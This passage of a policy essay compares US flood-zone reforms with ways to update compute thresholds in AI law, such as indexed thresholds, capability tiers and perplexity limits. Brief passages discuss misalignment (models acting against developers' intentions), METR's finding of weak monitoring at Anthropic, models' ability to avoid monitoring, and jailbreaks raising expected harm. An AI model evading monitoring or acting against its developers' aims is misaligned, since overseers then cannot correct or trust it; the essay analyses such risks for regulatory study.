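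A regulator can also usually correct an AI threshold more easily than an export limit. Once an American company had shipped a computer to China, US officials had to visit it to check where it was, and in January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks. Raising the limit let more computers leave the country, and lowering it later wouldn't have brought them back. An AI company usually keeps its model on its own computers, so a regulator that raised a threshold too far could lower it and apply the duties again. That would do much less good if the company had already published the model for anyone to download.

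## What has been tried in place of fixed flood zones?

Flood zones used to determine the price of federal flood insurance, which owners had to buy it, and where flood building rules applied. FEMA has since stopped using the zones to set prices, but their boundaries still determine who must buy insurance. Presidents have added and removed a safety margin for federally funded buildings, and FEMA has started work on maps that show degrees of risk. Warning systems don't need zones because they respond to rain and rising water.

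### A price for each property

Until October 2021, flood insurance premiums depended heavily on the flood zone, so an outdated map could produce a wrong price. *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025) describes the replacement pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0. FEMA estimates each property's average yearly flood loss with three private computer models and accounts for the building's replacement cost. The inputs include the distance to water, the types of flooding, the foundation, the height of the lowest floor and past claims, according to *FEMA's National Flood Mapping Program and the Importance of Flood Hazard Identification* (Association of State Floodplain Managers, 2025).

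Suppose a house has a 4 percent chance each year of a shallow flood that does $10,000 of damage, and a 1 percent chance of a deep one that does $50,000. Its expected loss is 0.04 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $50,000, or $900 a year. The premium starts from that figure whichever side of the flood zone boundary the house is on.

The new prices suggest that the old ones were too high in some places and too low in others. Neptune Flood's *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* reports that the median price of a new policy fell 27 percent in coastal zones exposed to waves but rose 90 percent in Alabama and 78 percent in Louisiana. Neptune sells private flood insurance, so it has an interest in how people see federal prices.

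Most owners faced an increase. Gourevitch and colleagues compared what policyholders paid in September 2022 with the full price for their risk. They found a gap of $433 a year (63 percent) in the median zip code and $2,072 (279 percent) in the most affected zip codes.

The 2014 law limits most yearly increases to 18 percent for a main home, so existing customers move to the full price gradually. At that rate, a premium takes three annual increases to rise by 63 percent and nine to rise by 279 percent. GAO estimated that 95 percent of policies might not reach full price until 2037, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Neptune calculated that about 56 percent had reached it by June 2026. Both figures could be right, since the largest increases take longest. New customers pay the full price immediately,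 so two owners of identical houses can pay very different amounts.

To measure the effect on coverage, Gourevitch and colleagues sorted zip codes into four groups by expected price increase. They compared the three groups with larger increases to the group where prices would rise by 8 percent or less. The table shows the differences by October 2024, except in the income columns, which show averages over the six months up to then.

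| Expected price increase | Existing policies | New policies | New policies, poorest quarter of zip codes | New policies, richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −5% | −11% | −25% | −7% |
| 34–94% | −9% | −24% | −46% | −18% |
| More than 94% | −13% | −39% | −60% | −32% |

The comparison group also had the new pricing, so these figures don't show the reform's total effect. Private insurers probably gained some, but not all, of the lost customers. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the federal program lost 224,000 residential policies, while private companies gained 75,000.

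Gourevitch and colleagues found no significant difference between the declines inside and outside the high-risk zone, although the law requires many owners inside it to stay insured. Lenders may be enforcing this requirement unevenly, or more owners in the zone may lack a federally backed mortgage.

There is only weak evidence that more accurate insurance prices have the expected effect of discouraging people from living in dangerous places. Earlier research that Gourevitch and colleagues cite found that many households dropped their insurance after price increases and stayed where they were. About a third of the dropped policies coincided with a home sale, but the new owners were less likely to have insurance.

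FEMA estimates that about 77 percent of policyholders now pay more than they otherwise would have, according to a February letter from a group of senators (Office of Senator Cassidy, 2026). The senators argue that falling coverage threatens the program. FEMA told them in November 2025 that the new method was necessary for prices to reflect true risk (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cassidy, Kennedy, Republican Colleagues Call for End to Biden-Era Flood Insurance Premiums*). Louisiana and nine other states sued FEMA over the method in 2023.

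Part of the complaint is that owners can't inspect the private models behind their premiums. They can still appeal a flood map, but a successful appeal no longer changes the premium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Current Rating Structure*. This should weaken the pressure Pralle described for smaller zones, but it won't remove it, because owners whose property is taken out of the zone still avoid the duty to insure and the building rules. In the coastal wave zone, for instance, new buildings must stand on pilings, posts, piers or columns.

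Pralle favors larger flood zones, arguing in the Maxwell School's *Pralle Discusses Federal Flood Insurance, Flood Maps in Grist Article* (2022) that they would bring in more policyholders and lower premiums for everyone.

The loss of policies could also leave FEMA with less money for maps, because a fee on each federal policy helps pay for them. In May 2026 a presidential review council recommended moving some policies to private insurers, which don't collect that fee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the council offered no way to replace the money. It also warns that private insurers could take the safer properties and leave the riskier ones to the federal program, which can't refuse a customer because of risk.

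### Building above the mapped flood level

A safety margin allows for future change at the time of construction, so nobody has to revise the map in time. Suppose the mapped level of the 1 percent flood is 100 feet above sea level, and the true level rises 0.4 feet every ten years. The table shows how long a house's lowest floor stays above the true level.

| Lowest floor | Margin | If the map was right at first | If the map was one foot too low |
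|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | None | No time | Already too low |
| 102 feet | 2 feet | 50 years | 25 years |
| 103 feet | 3 feet | 75 years | 50 years |

The margin covers both old mapping errors and new changes in the hazard, so a foot used up by one isn't available for the other. It can also widen the area where the rules apply. On ground that rises one foot in every hundred, adding two feet of height moves the boundary 200 feet farther from the water.

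The Federal Flood Risk Management Standard applied this idea to federally funded projects. FEMA's *Updates to Floodplain Management and Protection of Wetlands Regulations* (2024) gave three main ways to set the height. One added two feet to the mapped level for ordinary projects and three feet for critical ones, such as hospitals. Another used the 0.2 percent flood, often called the 500-year flood. FEMA preferred the third, which estimated future flooding at each site from climate science, because a fixed margin can be too small in one place and needlessly expensive in another.

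FEMA's figures are too incomplete to show whether the standard was worth its cost. For public buildings, its higher estimate was $133.3 million in costs and $54.4 million in benefits, both over 60 years and discounted at 7 percent a year. But the costs were for five extra feet and the benefits for only one, because FEMA had no data on the value of the other four. It also couldn't put a value on stronger roads and bridges or on lives saved. FEMA judged that the full benefits would justify the cost.

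The standard itself proved less durable than the buildings it was meant to protect.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | President Obama creates the standard |
| August 2017 | President Trump revokes it |
| May 2021 | President Biden reinstates it |
| September 9, 2024 | FEMA's full rule takes effect |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump rescinds the standard |
| March 25, 2025 | FEMA stops applying it |
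| July 10, 2026 | The housing department, HUD, proposes to drop most of its own version |

FEMA had applied parts of the standard since 2022, but the full rule operated for only about six and a half months. When FEMA stopped applying the rule, it said the change would let communities rebuild faster and more cheaply (FEMA, 2025). It now uses the 1 percent flood for ordinary projects and the 0.2 percent flood for critical ones, so critical projects keep some margin. As of July 2026, FEMA hadn't formally proposed to repeal its rule, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Rescinds Flood Rule that Saves Homes, Lives and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

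Nixon Peabody's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain rule* (2026) reports that HUD expects its proposal to save between $4.5 million and $85 million a year in construction costs. About 9 percent of existing public housing lies in the larger floodplain that the standard created. The National Housing Law Project objects that the change would put low-income families at greater risk of displacement, injury and death. HUD first sent the proposal to the White House for review on July 7, 2025, one business day after the Texas floods. According to the advocacy group PEER, HUD shelved it that month and later revived it. The floods seem to have delayed the proposal, but it was public a year later.

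To make new houses cheaper and increase supply, HUD (2026) has also temporarily waived part of a rule requiring new homes with federally insured mortgages to stand two feet above the mapped flood level. States can set margins that don't depend on the president. Wisconsin and Indiana, for example, generally require new houses in the floodplain to stand two feet above the flood level.

In 2023, FEMA's mapping advisers proposed accounting for future change in flood maps by drawing two larger zones. The zone based on present conditions would have determined who must buy flood insurance, and the zone based on future conditions would have determined where building rules apply. Undark's *U.S. Flood Risk Maps Are Badly Outdated, But Trump Slows Reforms* (2025) reports that the Trump administration disbanded the group in January 2025. FEMA never published the group's 2024 report.

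### Maps that show degrees of risk

A graded map would show how likely flooding is at each place instead of dividing all land into two categories. It could show a different likelihood for each of three houses near the same river.

| House | Yearly chance of flooding | Chance over 30 years | Inside the present zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 79% | Yes |
| B | 1.1% | 28% | Yes |
| C | 0.9% | 24% | No |

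Houses A and B have the same legal status, although A is far more likely to flood. B and C face almost the same risk, but only B's owner may have to buy insurance. A graded map would show how much their risks differ, and a small correction would slightly change a house's estimated risk instead of moving the house into another legal category.

FEMA began work on an alternative to fixed flood zones in 2019 through a project called Future of Flood Risk Data. FEMA's *The Future of Flood Risk Data (FFRD)* (2020) lists a shift "from binary to graduated risk analysis" among its aims. The project models floods expected anywhere from once every 5 years to once every 2,000 years on average, and includes heavy rain and the danger that remains behind dams and levees. FEMA's *About FFRD* says the results should include a measure of their uncertainty, which current maps don't show because they mark the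 flood zone with a single line.

The project's status is unclear. The floodplain managers' association expected FEMA to complete three pilots in 2025 and 2026, but in August 2025 Undark could find little public information about the project beyond the 2020 fact sheet and a 2023 Army Corps of Engineers report. Current and former employees said FEMA had also told staff to stop work on future climate risks. In October 2026 GAO was still asking Congress to have FEMA collect and publish risk data for individual properties, so the project hasn't yet met that need.

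States already do some of the flood mapping. After Hurricane Floyd in 1999, North Carolina took over its flood maps in partnership with FEMA. It measured ground heights across the state from the air, and its public website shows the flood risk to individual buildings. Even so, the official map for Liz Barker's neighbourhood outside Asheville was more than 14 years old when Hurricane Helene hit.

State and local programs also depend on federal money. More than 300 partners helped FEMA make maps in fiscal year 2023, when FEMA's $85 million investment drew another $120 million from mapping partners. The leader of the Illinois mapping team told Undark that a late grant put the team at risk of dissolving in 2025. The Association of State Floodplain Managers reported further cuts to partner funding in July 2026.

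Private companies can cover the whole country much faster. Their national totals may be useful even when their results for individual houses are not. In a 2024 study, Jochen Schubert, Katharine Mach and Brett Sanders compared First Street's data for Los Angeles County with a model that included the local drains. The two had only about a one in four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk. FEMA uses three models to set insurance prices, which may reduce the effect of one model's mistakes, but not of a mistake they all share.

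Owners also have little recourse against a private score. The floodplain managers' association reports that First Street generally doesn't change its scores over individual disputes, while FEMA must let owners and communities challenge its maps. The association represents many people who work with FEMA's maps, so it has reason to defend them. But First Street itself describes its data as "complementary to FEMA flood maps."

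### Warnings when the water rises

A warning can reach people whose homes are outside the flood zone. On the morning of the Helene flood, Barker received a flash flood emergency alert by phone, and the neighbourhood was under a mandatory evacuation order. Barker and a teenage daughter left before the flood made their house uninhabitable, according to ABC News' *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners* (2026).

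A warning system combines rainfall, river levels and forecasts to estimate where water will go in the next few hours. It can work even when the flood zone boundary is out of date, but it can fail if a gauge breaks, a phone has no signal, or people have no plan for leaving. Texas investigators blamed Camp Mystic for failing to evacuate in time, not for the flood map.

Bangladesh provides stronger evidence than one family's escape of how many lives warnings can save. A cyclone there killed about 140,000 people in 1991, while another severe one killed around 4,000 in 2007. Between the two, the country improved its warnings, but it also built shelters and coastal defences, and the storms weren't identical, so the fall in deaths can't be attributed to warnings alone.

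Local flood warning systems in the United States have lost federal support. EHN's *Trump's FEMA cuts leave flood-prone communities without early warning systems* reports that the Trump administration cancelled or withdrew grants under programs that had paid for warning systems, buyouts of flood-prone homes and other protection.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Speed | Who pays | Can owners challenge it? | Who bears a mistake | Evidence |
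|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-level prices | Immediate for new customers, years for many others | Policyholders | A map appeal doesn't change the price | Owners if the price is too high, the federal program if too low | Good data on prices and coverage, little on flood damage |
| Safety margins | Immediate for new buildings, none for most old ones | Builders and public funds | The mapped level is open to appeal, and the public can comment on the margin | Builders if too high, later occupants if too low | Mostly cost and damage projections |
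| Graded maps | Slow so far | Mainly public funds | Yes if FEMA keeps its present process, rarely for private scores | Depends on the rules attached to the map | Mostly design arguments |
| Warnings | Minutes to days | Mainly public funds | Not in time to matter | People in the flood's path | Fewer deaths in some countries, with several possible causes |

Acting faster often weakens the right to object. FEMA can raise a new customer's price without the 90-day appeal period that a new map requires, but an owner with better data than FEMA then has less chance to use it. Flood warnings have to skip appeals because there is no time to hold one while a river is rising, but an annual insurance bill isn't that urgent.

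Even with a graded map, Congress would still have to choose a cut-off for mandatory insurance, because an owner facing a 0.9 percent risk must either be required to buy it or not. As a partial solution, GAO has proposed requiring lenders to give a flood insurance quote to everyone with a federally backed mortgage. Owners outside the zone would then see a price for their risk, though they could still decline the insurance.

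## What could replace a fixed tier in AI law?

A fixed threshold has advantages, and most replacements give up some of them. Companies start planning the hardware for a large model 3 to 12 months before training begins, and training takes another 2 to 6 months, according to Erben and colleagues. A company that starts planning a model today might therefore finish it in 5 to 18 months. With a fixed threshold, the company knows from the start which duties will apply to the finished model. If the threshold moved every six months, it could move three times before the model was ready.

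Courts can also apply a fixed number fairly easily. A judge can decide whether a model took more than 10^25 operations to train using a count and a definition of what to count, but would have to weigh testimony from each side's experts to decide whether the model is dangerous. Officials also can't change a number in a statute at a company's request. By contrast, FEMA could redraw Syracuse's flood zone, which gave the city a reason to spend years pressing for a smaller one.

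Even if a threshold stays fixed at 10^25 operations, people can dispute which operations count, and what the total represents can change. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of training compute encourages developers to design training methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

How much an outdated threshold matters depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. If the company only has to file a short report, including too many models does little harm. Lawmakers can also set the threshold low on purpose to leave a safety margin, as flood rules do by adding two feet to the mapped flood level. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a threshold ten times lower than necessary allows for about two years of progress.

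### Updating the number

The smallest change would be to keep training compute as the measure and move the threshold. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise it to 10^26 floating-point operations now, though they accept that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover more than the leading models. Their study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It describes three ways to keep the threshold up to date: a formula, scheduled reviews, and continuous assessment by an expert body.

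The formula would tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at one tenth of its compute. The table shows how such a threshold would change over a year if the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations at the start and this figure grew smoothly by a factor of 4.5 by the end.

| Date | Largest known run | Threshold | Position of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Above |
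| April | 7.3 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 | Above |
| July | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Below |
| October | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Below |
| Next January | 2.3 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^26 | Below |

The model in the last column drops below the threshold in late April, less than four months after the start, even though the model itself hasn't changed. This works for a regulator who wants to watch only the leading models, but not for one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

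Real training runs also grow in jumps. Suppose a leading company announces in April that it has finished a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. The threshold then rises from 7.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the extra duties no longer apply to any model in between. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could time such disclosures to influence the threshold. A company with several older models in that range would gain by announcing early, while one whose rivals had models there might prefer to say nothing, to keep the rivals' duties in place.

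The regulator would also have to check the announced figure. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model, and treating a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence of a false report. A company that inflated both estimates threefold would pass this check and triple the threshold for everyone. Cloud companies' records could help expose the inflation, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from companies or governments elsewhere.

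Using the long-term trend in training compute would make the threshold harder to manipulate. The law could, for instance, raise it by a factor of 4.5 every year, and companies would know the figure years ahead. But if growth slowed, the threshold could overtake the largest training run. If the threshold started at 5 × 10^25 and the largest run only doubled each year from 5 × 10^26, after three years the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^27 and the largest run 4 × 10^27, leaving no model in the strictest class.

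With scheduled reviews, the regulator would reconsider the threshold at fixed times. Erben and colleagues think twice a year would be ideal. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much efficiency has risen. Because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, each new threshold would have to allow for compute to roughly double before the next review. To reduce surprises, the regulator could publish a non-binding range for future thresholds.

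A company that knows the review dates can time its training runs to take advantage of them. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and the published range suggests that it will double in July. A company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could avoid the stricter duties by delaying the run a few weeks. Reviewers may also lack good evidence on efficiency, because testing new methods at the scale of the largest models is extremely expensive. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for their own experiments, in which researchers remove one technique at a time to see how much it contributed.

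An expert body that watches the field continuously could respond to a sudden breakthrough without waiting for the next review. It would also build expertise that a committee meeting twice a year might not. But companies would have less warning of rule changes and could still try to influence them. A company might reveal a new capability in a model it never releases, just to provoke a stricter threshold for its competitors.

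Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this continuous approach in the body of their study, but their summary recommends reviews twice a year. The two approaches could work together if permanent staff followed the field all year and normally changed the figure only on set dates, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs between those dates.

We have little direct evidence on any of these designs because no AI law has used them for long. The closest precedent is the American export limit on computers. Presidents raised it seven times without establishing how much computing power was dangerous, and revising it more often wouldn't have fixed that.

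### Regulating the developer

Lawmakers could instead decide which companies need close supervision and apply the duties to all of those companies' advanced work. California, New York and Illinois already do this in part with their $500 million revenue thresholds.

Revenue has practical advantages as a test because accountants already measure it and a better training algorithm doesn't change it directly. Some duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers or securing the computers that store models, also suit a company better than a single model. A test based on the company could cover models it uses only internally and small models it distils from large ones.

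A revenue threshold can put lighter duties on a small firm with a strong model than on a large firm with a weaker one. Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion but earns $40 million a year, and it trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In New York it would have only the lighter duties, which don't include a full plan for catastrophic risk. A company with $5 billion in revenue from other products would have the full duties for a much weaker model trained with just over 10^26 operations.

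The New York test also uses the previous year's revenue. If the startup's model brings in $3 billion in 2027, the startup becomes a large developer only in 2028, so it has the lighter duties for much of the year in which its product spreads fastest. A developer that lets anyone download its models for free might never earn enough to qualify.

A threshold based on research spending would cover this startup earlier, because a company spends the money before it has a finished model to sell. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a startup spending $1.2 billion on AI research would be above it even with no revenue. But regulators would need detailed rules about what counts as research spending. A company rents the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, so it could describe some training costs as customer service. A cloud company might also provide computing power in exchange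 for shares, with no payment that looks like research spending.

Both tests work best while advanced AI remains expensive. Erben and colleagues observe that a small number of well-resourced organisations still develop most frontier models, so for now a test based on money would probably catch most of them. The test will become less reliable as strong models get cheaper. A developer that repeated DeepSeek-R1's success with relatively little compute might spend far less than the leaders. The law would need another way to cover such a developer, such as letting a regulator designate a company whose models perform unusually well.

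### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, rather than on compute or money. The EU has gone some way towards one with its voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

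Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code writes its own framework for managing systemic risk. The framework divides each kind of risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might set a low tier for models that help beginners use known flaws and a high tier for models that can break into a well-defended network by themselves. A model's tier determines which safeguards it needs.

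If a new training method makes a model twice as capable with the same compute, good tests should detect the change, and the model should move to a higher tier. The compute threshold can't detect that change. But the Code's tiers don't fully replace the threshold, because they apply after a model has crossed it. A developer whose models are all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP generally has no duty to manage systemic risk.

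Companies that sign the Code also have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. METR's (2025) template framework, which is based on the Code, has a separate section for these estimates. A company might predict, for example, that by autumn 2027 it will have a model that can break into well-defended networks. The regulator could then prepare tests and safeguards before the model exists. FEMA's flood maps, by contrast, don't show when a house is about to become high-risk.

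Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a meeting at which the Commission and the companies discussed more structured ways to make these forecasts. The Commission is also considering combining forecasts from the whole industry, including on compute, efficiency and the supply of data. A combined forecast could help the regulator notice when one company expects a dangerous capability two years earlier than the others do, or when a company's forecasts are consistently too late. There doesn't yet appear to be a public record of how accurate the companies' forecasts have been.

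A capability isn't the same as a risk, though. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on an expert meeting organised by the University of Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that tiers should reflect expected harm (how likely a harm is and how bad it would be) wherever researchers can estimate it. In one of the memo's examples, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable while a 5 percent chance is not.

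Suppose a model creates a 0.5 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. Then somebody publishes a reliable way to get around the model's refusals, and the chance rises to 2 percent, which raises the expected harm to $200 million a year. If a higher tier begins at $100 million a year, the model has moved into it without further training. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend classifying models repeatedly, from before training until after release, and reassessing them when attackers become more capable.

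They also recommend a safety buffer, so that a model near a boundary goes into the higher tier. With a 50% buffer, the regulator in this example would place any model with an estimated harm above $50 million in the tier that begins at $100 million. The buffer should be larger when the measurements are less certain or the possible harm is worse. This is like building above the mapped flood level, except that better measurement could later reduce the buffer.

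The figures in the example are much more precise than those researchers can usually produce. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a promising place to start, because companies already report many attacks, and because small incidents will probably come before large ones. They are less confident about loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously. For harms that nobody can measure, they suggest defining tiers by scenarios.

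Capability tests show only the least a model can do, because a user with more time or better tools may get more out of it. A model can also be weak at most tasks and excellent at one that the testers left out. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit represents an equal increase. A model that scores five points below a threshold could be one small improvement or several years away from reaching it. This problem affects buffers and forecasts, though a simple test of whether a model can complete a dangerous task partly avoids it.

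### Who writes and checks the tiers

Companies can revise their own tiers much faster than lawmakers can revise tiers set in law. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it at least four times by February 2026. OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework 16 months after the first, and Google DeepMind published three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and September 2025. The European compute threshold did not change over the same period.

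The same freedom lets a company relax a rule just before it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to disclose any such change publicly. A careless company could therefore lead a more careful one to weaken its standards. Caputo and colleagues accept that companies know the most about their own models, but they think governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable.

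An outside review of a company's risk assessment gives some idea of how much a regulator could rely on such assessments. In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

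That reason won't hold for long if the models keep improving. A tier that is right today can be wrong for the next model, even if the company repeats every step of the assessment. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that reads only published reports could miss such problems. This is one review of one company, but it is a fairly demanding test, since Anthropic had produced a detailed report and given outsiders access to unpublished material.

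### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would use how well a model predicts text as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman supported the idea and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

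This would be stricter than the tiers in current AI law, because a company above a European or American threshold can usually keep training as long as it meets its duties. A company that reached one of these limits would have to stop training until it met the conditions for going further.

The measure is perplexity, which comes from a model's pretraining loss. Whenever the model predicts the next token, it gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

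perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. The table takes OpenAI's loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

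| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 |

An important advantage of loss over training compute is that a limit on loss would account for more efficient pretraining without needing revision. When a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the compute total may stay the same, but the loss falls.

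The proposal leaves out most of what a law would need. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Timing would also be difficult. At the pace METR calculated for 2026, a company with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about half a year, compared with roughly three years at the earlier pace.

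*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki concedes. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to a particular dangerous ability, and it misses progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some text is impossible to predict.

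A common test could make the figures easier to compare, but companies would have to reveal valuable information. According to a passage quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's results because they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A legal limit would force every developer to give this information to a regulator, though not necessarily to the public.

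Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on overall capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though reinforcement learning had made o3 the stronger model.

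Such a limit would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and there is evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that Anthropic also raised the concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit loosened.

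Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one in a hundred tokens in the test text contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a one-in-a-million probability. These tokens would add 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14, to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 could then appear to have a loss of nearly 0.84, worse than the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A regulator would probably notice a missing letter, but a company could choose an omission that is harder to spot.

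Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe. They support limits on perplexity as part of a larger set of rules, but prefer other ways to slow development. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the results for downloadable models also hold for the leading companies. That would still give regulators more time.

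Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additional measures would cover more of the danger but bring back the difficulties of capability testing. Both companies also have a stake in the choice, because a limit on one kind of training would affect each differently.

### Letting events correct the line

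Lawmakers could also accept that a threshold will be wrong in some cases and prepare to correct it after incidents. Incident reports can reveal dangers that no test found. Under the European rules, according to the law firm BCLP, a developer that signs the Code has two days to report that its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office and the companies, at a meeting on July 17, also discussed supplementing earlier tests with information about how people use released models.

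However, the duty to report applies only to systemic-risk models. If someone uses a model below 10^25 FLOP to help attack a hospital, its developer has no equivalent duty under those rules. The regulator therefore learns least about the models that could show whether the threshold is too high. Flood insurance claims have a similar bias, because far fewer people have insurance outside the high-risk zone. Requiring short reports from developers of models below the threshold would be a small burden and would provide some of the missing evidence.

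After an incident, a regulator might want to act on one model without changing the threshold for every model. The Commission can already place an individual model in the strictest class, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A small model that is excellent at one dangerous task and poor at everything else might not qualify. A broader power could cover such a model, but developers would find it harder to predict when the regulator would use it.

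The law could also list events that require a review. For example, the regulator could be required to begin one within 30 days if a model below the threshold caused a serious incident or matched a leading model on an agreed set of tests. DeepSeek-R1 would probably have met the second condition in January 2025. Such a clause would make new evidence harder to ignore, but FEMA's five-year reviews show that requiring a review doesn't guarantee a revision.

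An expiry clause puts more pressure on the regulator. For instance, the threshold might lapse at the end of 2028 unless the Commission confirmed or replaced it. If the duties lapsed too, companies that disliked them could escape them by delaying the decision. If the threshold instead fell automatically to 10^24, those companies would have a strong reason to want a decision on time, and the public would stay protected in the meantime.

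The AI Act has a weak expiry clause. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years, but it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects, and nobody has to reconsider the threshold itself. The federal flood insurance program has a stronger clause, because Congress must renew it. Since 2017 Congress has mostly passed many short extensions, and it let the program lapse during the autumn 2025 government shutdown. The deadline interrupted sales of new policies but did not produce a lasting agreement on reform.

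### How the designs compare

Few of these designs have been in use for long, so the comparison is based mostly on how they would work. A law could also combine them, for example by using a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models and capability tiers to decide what those developers must do next.

| Design | Speed of correction | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Legal certainty |
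|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | None without a formal change | Good | Moderate, since distillation and new training methods can avoid it | High |
| Threshold indexed to the largest run | Immediate | Good if companies report honestly | Low, since one announcement can move it | Moderate, since the formula is known but the next figure isn't |
| Scheduled reviews | About six months | Good for compute, poor for efficiency | Moderate, since companies can plan around the dates | Fairly high |
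| Continuous expert assessment | Days to months | Depends on staff and access | Moderate, since companies can time what they disclose | Moderate to low |
| Revenue test | Up to a year behind a fast-growing firm | Very good | Fairly high if affiliates count | High |
| Research spending test | Earlier than revenue | Moderate | Moderate, since companies can relabel costs | Moderate |
| Capability tiers | As fast as the tests | Good for some tasks, poor for overall risk | Low if companies set and check their own tiers, higher with outside access | Low to moderate |
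| Limit on prediction loss | Immediate for pretraining, none for later training | Good within a company, poor between companies | Low on its own | Moderate once there is a common test |
| Incident reports and single designations | Days to report, longer to act | Good for reported harm, poor for near misses | Moderate, since companies may hide or play down incidents | Low for models near the line |
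| Expiry clause | Set by the deadline | Very good | Depends on what happens if nobody acts | High until the deadline, low as it approaches |
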